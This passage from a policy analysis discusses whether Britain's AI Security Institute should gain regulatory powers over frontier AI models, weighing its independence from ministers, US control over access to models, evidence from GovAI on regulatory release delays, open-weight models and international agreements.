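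The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and administrators and worked on all of the Commission's AI policy, so fewer people were available for frontier testing than at the British institute. Although the law gives the office both roles, it still relies on contractors for some of the expertise. In 2025 it sought bids for about €9 million of technical work on dangers such as cyber-attacks, weapons and loss of control.

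The office's enforcement powers over these models began only on 2 August 2026. Four months is too short a time to show whether developers will become more guarded, or whether the office will act against a powerful company when its own test results are uncertain. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

### Independence from ministers

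Putting the regulator in a separate body does not make either organisation independent of the government. The Institute's independence from ministers depends on who appoints its leaders, pays for it, gives it instructions and can reverse its decisions. The government currently holds all four powers.

Burnham's July reorganisation shows how little protection the Institute has. It brought the testing of frontier AI closer to ministers, while the same Cabinet Office announcement set up a new agency to run staff recruitment, pensions and the government's car service "at arm's length".

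While Jade Leung was the Institute's chief technology officer, she also advised the Prime Minister on AI. Narayan credited her with establishing AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for data centres, according to the Cabinet Office. There is no sign that her advisory role affected any test. But a regulator's chief scientist could not credibly hold that role while deciding whether a company investing in one of those zones may release a model.

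The government is also involved in the Institute's dealings with Parliament. Byrne (2026) sent Narayan a copy of *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, in which he chased the Institute about its delayed meeting with MPs. *AI adoption, safety and governance* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) lists Henry de Zoete, the Institute's director, as a witness for 13 October alongside the Cabinet Office's most senior official. The head of an independent regulator would normally answer for its decisions in person, without a permanent secretary alongside them.

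An Act could change this, a lesson the Tony Blair Institute drew from two earlier bodies. The government promised to make the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation independent but never did, and the Institute thought this had made it less effective. The National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patients' data, has had statutory independence from the health department since 2019. The Guardian publishes guidance and leaves enforcement to the ICO. But it is a small office with a narrow subject, and it has never had to stay independent in dealings between a minister and some of the world's richest companies.

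Arm's-length status does not fully protect a regulator from ministers either. In January 2025 Marcus Bokkerink left as chair of the Competition and Markets Authority after ministers decided he was not doing enough for economic growth. His interim replacement, Doug Gurr, had run Amazon in Britain. The business secretary at the time was Jonathan Reynolds, who now opposes compulsory AI testing. An AI regulator's chair would need a fixed term and protection against dismissal except for serious failure or misconduct.

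A body at arm's length from ministers can still have close ties to developers. In a House of Commons letter of September 2026, Chi Onwurah challenged the government over Matt Clifford's plan to remain chair of ARIA, an arm's-length research agency, while taking a global lobbying job at Anthropic. She called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having him stand aside from particular decisions.

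Ministers should keep some control, since the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is right that unelected experts should not decide how much danger the public must accept. The Treasury keeps some control over monetary policy by setting the inflation target, which the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet. Since 1998 the Treasury has also had an emergency power to direct the Bank on monetary policy, but has never used it. Ministers could likewise propose risk thresholds for Parliament to approve, and leave the regulator to apply them to particular models.

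Under workplace safety law, ministers can give the Health and Safety Executive general directions but cannot tell it how to enforce the law in a particular case. The same rule for AI would stop a minister from quietly sparing a company from enforcement because it had promised a large investment. Parliament could let ministers overrule the regulator in an emergency if they published their reasons. Under the Tony Blair Institute's interim arrangement, by contrast, ministers would decide the penalties themselves, which the paper warns could politicise enforcement.

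National security makes it harder for outsiders to see whether the Institute is independent. In January 2026 an MP asked whether the Institute had tested the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. Narayan replied that the government did not give "a running commentary" on such tests. The government can easily justify keeping the details of a weapons test secret, but it is much less obvious why the public should not know which companies let the Institute test their models.

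Secrecy would matter more if the Institute could stop a model's release. The Freedom of Information Act exempts information that GCHQ has supplied, directly or indirectly, and information relating to GCHQ. Some of the Institute's most important work involves the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. A developer might face an order based partly on evidence that neither it nor the public could see, and the public would be unable to tell whether the decision was sound or political.

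A regulator outside the intelligence community could publish the date, the model, the type of danger and the action taken, while keeping the test secret. Parliament could also let its Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can see classified material, examine the Institute's work. The Prime Minister can remove sensitive passages from the committee's reports, so its scrutiny would be only a partial check.

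The table compares the designs as their supporters describe them. Better drafting could improve any of them, especially on independence.

| Design | Candour | Expertise | Speed | Independence from ministers | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Institute becomes the regulator (Apollo Research, ControlAI) | Weakest for voluntary disclosures, though licences could compel some information | Strong, but cases would compete with research | Fastest once Parliament has passed the powers | Weak inside a department unless the Act limits ministers' directions | One body answers for everything, but it judges its own tests |
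| The Institute becomes an independent body without regulatory powers (Tony Blair Institute) | Good if the law limits what it passes on | Strong, with more time for research | Quick to warn, slow to act | Better for testing, poor while ministers set penalties | Public reports, but no clear owner of the decision to stop a model |
| The Institute advises a new regulator (closest to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee) | Good with the same limits | Strong if the regulator has some technical staff of its own | Slow to set up, with a handover in each case | Potentially the best, if both bodies have statutory protection | Clearest, because outsiders can judge the evidence and the decision separately |
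| The Institute supports sector regulators (the government's present approach) | Little change from today | Strong on uses of AI, weak on frontier models | Quick to begin, but nobody can act before release | Varies by regulator, and the Institute stays under ministers | Scattered, with no body responsible for a release |

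## Regulating models that are built abroad

Any body with these powers would use them mainly on foreign companies, because almost all frontier models come from the United States or China. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but an American company owns it. Parliament can extend an Act to developers abroad, as ministers have tried to do in the cyber security bill, but a company with little to lose in Britain may ignore it.

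### What Britain could use against a foreign developer

A regulator's strongest leverage over a foreign company comes from the company's sales in Britain. It could fine a company that has British customers, or forbid it to sell to them until it complied. Offices and staff in Britain help too, because a court can enforce an order against a British subsidiary much more easily than against its parent in California. OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices in London. A data centre in Britain is less useful, because if the regulator ordered its operator to stop running a model, the developer could serve the same customers from Ireland.

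In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board with almost no presence in Britain, £20,000 for failing to answer a request for information under the Online Safety Act. 4chan refused to pay and had already sued Ofcom in an American court.

The leading AI developers have much more at stake. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer earns £20 billion a year, £800 million of it in Britain, and that a British testing law would cost it £10 million a year. It would lose far more by leaving than by complying. But suppose the law also made the company delay each new model worldwide by a month. If a tenth of its revenue depended on having the newest model, each delay would cost about £170 million, and four delays a year would cost nearly as much as it earned in Britain. The company would probably launch on time elsewhere and a month late in Britain. A developer with substantial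 revenue in Britain is therefore more likely to release models late there than to withdraw completely.

The Institute's testing also benefits developers, who get free help finding weaknesses from people with access to government secrets, but developers can now get outside reviews elsewhere. *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China* (Lin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic let six METR researchers see roughly as much as the company's in-house risk assessors do. METR does not need permission to publish what it finds, although Anthropic can make it withhold some kinds of information, such as details of the model's architecture. A developer with a review like this has less need of one from the Institute.

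### Reynolds's argument and the replies

Jonathan Reynolds set out the government's position on the BBC on 6 December 2026 (Constantin reported the interview). He said independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, because Britain might impose one and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models". He argued that no country could pass such a law on its own, and that having rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. He also said that making the risks go away was "not as easy" as passing a law (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

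Part of this argument would hold even if every developer stayed. A ransomware gang abroad can attack a British hospital with a model that its developer has never launched in Britain. If a regulator delayed the British launch, the gang could have the model a month before the hospital's security staff did. Smith gives an example of what defenders could lose. In October, someone using OpenAI's tools found a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70% of websites use.

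This is a good reason not to block a model in Britain when people elsewhere can buy it, unless the danger comes from its use in Britain. It is a much weaker reason to reject compulsory testing, which Reynolds opposed. When testers find a weakness and the developer fixes it, the fix usually protects people in every country, including Britons whom foreign criminals might attack. Parliament could require developers to submit models for testing and keep the power to stop a release for rare cases.

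Officials fear that the Institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator, the Guardian reported. The fear has some basis, because Britain can regulate a launch in Britain much more easily than a launch in America. A company could release a model in the United States on Monday, hand it to the Institute on Tuesday and wait for permission to sell it in Britain. The Institute would have a legal right to the model but would get it later than it often does now. To prevent this, the Act would have to let a company sell a model in Britain only if it gave the Institute access before releasing the model anywhere.

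Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is right about the law, and other industries accept similar terms. A drug company, for example, needs approval to sell a medicine in Britain even if it developed the drug abroad. Chi Onwurah had already questioned the reliance on voluntary commitments in her September letter to Narayan.

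The day before Reynolds spoke, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, was at the Doha Forum in Qatar, where she asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to let independent testers examine their models before release. She wanted this to become normal practice and compared it with safety checks on aircraft and medicines, Business Quarter reported. She was addressing companies and did not call for a British Act, so she and Reynolds could both be right, but it was awkward for him that an intelligence chief thought testing so important.

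Metreweli also said that the Institute receives £80 million a year, while the world spends more than £2 trillion on AI. *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin, 2026) gives the Institute's budget as about 0.004% of that total. Most global AI spending goes on things the Institute doesn't need to test, so the percentage exaggerates the Institute's shortage of money, though probably not the difficulty of keeping up.

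### Whether regulation has delayed new models

The best evidence on lost access is the study that Smith cited, *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. GovAI's researchers compared release dates in Britain and the EU with those in the United States, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each difference. Companies delayed or withheld about 26 of the releases (7%) in Britain and about 41 (11%) in the EU.

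Regulation does seem to have caused most of these delays. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of 68 cases mainly to regulation. They attributed nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. This supports Reynolds's general point that companies hold products back when the law makes a launch risky.

Data protection law usually caused the delays, especially its rules on training models with personal data. Models that handled images, sound or live video had more trouble than text models. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any releases. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied only from August 2025, and the EU could not enforce them until after the study ended.

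The delays that GovAI counted are a poor guide to what a testing law would cause, because a developer can give testers access for three weeks without changing the model, but cannot easily remove personal data from a model it has already trained. The way regulators behave does seem to matter, though. Britain and the EU have similar data protection laws, and GovAI thinks the EU probably had more delays because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. A British testing law that defined a frontier model clearly and set a fixed deadline would be less likely to delay launches than one that left both to later regulations.

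GovAI also found that whichever model ranked first on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which ranks models by overall ability, had always reached Britain without delay. EU users waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus while it was in first place, although businesses there could build on it from the start. Meta accounted for many of the delayed and withheld releases, with about 15% of its releases affected in Britain and 26% in the EU. Delays became less common over time, and in the first five months of 2026 the four companies held back no publicly released model from either market.

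The study has two weaknesses for this purpose. It relies partly on companies' public statements, and a company that dislikes a law has a reason to blame it for delaying a product that wasn't ready. It also covers a period when neither Britain nor the EU made developers submit models to a state tester, so it can't show how much delay that would cause.

### How developers have responded to other laws

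Companies blame more laws for delayed EU releases than GovAI does. Euronews (2026) lists the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act, which restricts the largest technology platforms, alongside data protection law. Apple cited the Digital Markets Act when it held back its AI features in the EU. Meta released Llama 4 everywhere except Europe, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*.

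Many of the products arrived eventually. Google's AI search summaries reached parts of the EU nine months after the United States, and Meta's chatbots took 18 months. OpenAI's video generator, Sora, was still unavailable in Britain and the EU in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025), but it launched in both the next month. Vera Jourová, then an EU commissioner, thought it acceptable for a product to arrive "one, two months, half a year later" if Europeans could be sure it was good for people, according to CEPA, a think tank.

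Open-weight models trail closed ones at cyber tasks by only four to seven months, so after a six-month delay, British defenders might get a model no better at hacking than one their attackers could download for free. A one-month delay would do much less harm.

Italy, whose economy is smaller than Britain's, got OpenAI to change ChatGPT by acting alone. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI shut off ChatGPT there. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy information, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training.

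In February 2025, Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for cloud storage from British users after the government reportedly ordered it to provide access to encrypted data. Apple feared that complying would weaken security for customers around the world, and American officials also pressed Britain to drop the demand. Developers would find a testing duty easier to accept, provided the Institute could keep a model safe during the tests. They have had some reason to doubt that it could since the incident in the summer of 2026.

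California has required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents since January 2026, and no leading developer has stopped selling its models there because of it. This is only modest evidence that developers would keep selling in Britain, because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in California and the state doesn't test models before release. New York's law takes effect only in January 2027, so nobody can yet judge how developers will respond to it. The federal government has also actively opposed state rules on frontier AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes.

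The EU is a closer comparison, since it is a foreign market with powers to demand information and restrict models. Most of the leading American developers signed its code of practice before it could fine them. But Britain has a much smaller market, so it could not assume that companies would accept separate British demands. It could reduce the risk that they would refuse by accepting the safety report a developer had already written for the EU and adding only the Institute's tests.

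### American control over access

In 2026 the American government interrupted British access to frontier models more than any British or European law. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, against Anthropic's most advanced models. The government barred Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stan. Anthropic withdrew both Fable, which was on general sale, and Mythos, which it supplied to selected organisations. It may have withdrawn Fable completely because a company can't easily tell the nationality of everyone who uses a public chatbot. Both models returned on 1 July.

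The White House then took a larger part in deciding who could use new models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen which organisations got their strongest cyber models. In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) reported that the administration had begun to dictate who got them. The administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official told CNBC that the administration did not approve companies' releases. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described the change as a shift of power from the companies to the government.

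The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director made the September request that kept new models from the Institute. An official defended it to Politico as "our policy with every new frontier model". That description is hard to reconcile with the Institute's earlier tests of American models before release, but it suggests that the request was more than a dispute about one product.

The Straits Times saw a softer attitude to international work on AI safety when the administration reversed the request in October. Two days before the reversal became public, President Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. That makes a British reporting duty easier to defend in Washington. A company that already has to report to American officials could send a report to London with little extra work, unless it contained American secrets.

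A British law could not have prevented the interruptions of June and September. If Britain ordered an American company to hand over a model and the United States ordered it not to, the company would almost certainly obey the United States. Unless the British Act made an exception for such cases, the regulator might then have to ban the model because Washington had refused to let the Institute see it, and British hospitals and businesses would lose access to it.

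The US government could use an exception to keep any model from the Institute. A standing agreement would be better. American officials could test a model first, for a limited number of days, and the Institute could then test it before launch. This is technically possible, since the British and American institutes tested two models together in late 2024, but the US government has since withdrawn from joint testing.

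Caputo and colleagues suggest that Britain should rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where it can and keep the power to act directly in an emergency. Britain's medicines regulator can already use approvals from trusted regulators abroad to speed up its own. But it can read the evidence behind a foreign decision, whereas American tests of a frontier model may be secret, and American officials may care more about dangers to their own systems than to Britain's. For emergencies, Caputo and colleagues propose that the law should cover foreign companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on Britain. This would cover a developer with no British office, but it would not ensure that the developer responded to the regulator.

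Reynolds's worry is more serious if the American government might punish Britain for a law that the companies themselves could accept. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered unfair to American technology companies. Ministers could lower that risk by applying the same duty to Chinese and British developers and by agreeing the testing timetable with Washington before introducing a bill.

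### Open-weight models

Britain has less influence over Chinese developers, who lead in open-weight models. Alibaba said in August 2026 that its Qwen models had been downloaded more than 3 billion times in six months, Lin reports. Many of those downloads will have been repeat or automatic, but there are still far too many copies for any government to trace. "Released models cannot be recalled," Metreweli said in Doha. If researchers later find a dangerous ability, the developer can publish a safer version, but anyone can keep using the old one.

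A British regulator could still control some of what happens next, if Parliament gave it the powers.

| Where someone uses the model | What a regulator could do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| On a British cloud company's computers | Order the company to stop hosting the model or to check its customers' identities | Stop customers from moving to a host abroad |
| In a product sold by a British business | Require safeguards, or ban the product | Stop people from using the model without the product |
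| In a hospital or government department | Ban the model from public contracts | Affect private buyers |
| On a private computer | Help police trace a user who commits a crime | Find every copy, or restore safeguards that someone has removed |

These controls would be most effective against careless businesses. A bank will stop using a banned model because it has a licence to protect and auditors who check its software, while a criminal with a private copy has neither. Rules on public contracts can also affect products sold to private customers, because a software firm that wants to sell to the NHS may avoid a banned model in all its products instead of maintaining two versions. But the ban would deprive legitimate users of a cheap model, so it would make most sense where a safer one of similar quality was available.

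The best time to act is before a developer publishes a model's parameters. The developer could first offer the model only through its own servers for a month or two, while outsiders tested it, and then decide whether to publish. A British regulator could demand this from a company that does business in Britain. It would have few ways to penalise a Chinese laboratory that gives its models away and has no office in Britain.

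Caputo and colleagues would therefore try to attract open-weight developers with free evaluations and safety certificates. A company hoping to sell support or hosting to European banks might well accept. The offer would appeal least to a developer that expected a bad result. A certificate for an open-weight model would also soon mislead if users could remove the safeguards that the Institute had tested. The Institute could avoid this by certifying only what the model could do without those safeguards.

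If none of this works, Britain can still prepare. Suppose the Institute finds that a closed American model can take over a network like those water companies use. If the recent gap between closed and open-weight models holds, an open-weight model might be able to do the same a few months later. The government could spend those months helping water companies repair their systems, but it would lose much of that time if the Institute could test the closed model only after its release. Testing American models before release therefore also helps protect Britain against open-weight models from China.

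### The G20 and the Manchester Compact

Because British power is limited, Burnham wants the G20 to agree a Manchester Compact in 2027. It would cover technical standards, transparency and independent verification. Business Quarter reports that he would keep the option of introducing protections at home before the negotiations ended.

The G20 has the right members for the compact, including the United States and China, where nearly all the leading developers are based, and the EU, which has the strongest rules. But it works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding, so the compact could easily turn out as vague and unenforceable as the Seoul commitments of 2024.

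Metreweli suggested that Britain and China could agree on crisis hotlines, incident reporting, testing, and the principle that humans must stay in control. A hotline would be easier to agree on than some other measures, because neither country would have to reveal how its models work, and it would be useful if an AI agent running in one country attacked hospitals in another. Verification would be much harder to agree on, because inspectors would need to see inside laboratories that the US and China both regard as strategic assets. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the Institute could act as an honest broker, since it belongs to neither of them. China may be less convinced, given the Institute's close ties to British intelligence and to American companies.

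Britain could also start with a smaller group of countries. In a speech at RUSI, a defence think tank, a British secretary of state argued for working more closely on AI with other "middle power" nations while keeping the relationship with the United States. If Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea all required the same test and accepted each other's results, a developer would need to pass only one test, but could lose access to all four markets if it didn't. This would largely answer Reynolds's objection to one country acting alone. The American government might still object, but it would have to raise the matter with four allies instead of one.

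Caputo and colleagues hoped in 2024 that Britain could lead such a group by legislating early. They used the term "London Effect" for the possibility that other countries might copy a good British law and companies might find it easier to follow its rules everywhere. Two years later the EU has powers over frontier models and Britain does not, so companies are more likely to treat the EU's rules as the common standard. Britain's remaining advantage is the Institute, whose tests other countries could adopt even if they ignored British laws.

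Parliament could pass a testing duty now that would take effect once, say, three other G20 members had adopted an equivalent one, so Burnham wouldn't have to choose between waiting for the G20 and acting alone. This would give developers notice and show other governments that Britain was already committed. If too few countries followed, the duty would never start, so Parliament might also want to set a date by which ministers had to ask for a vote on going ahead anyway.
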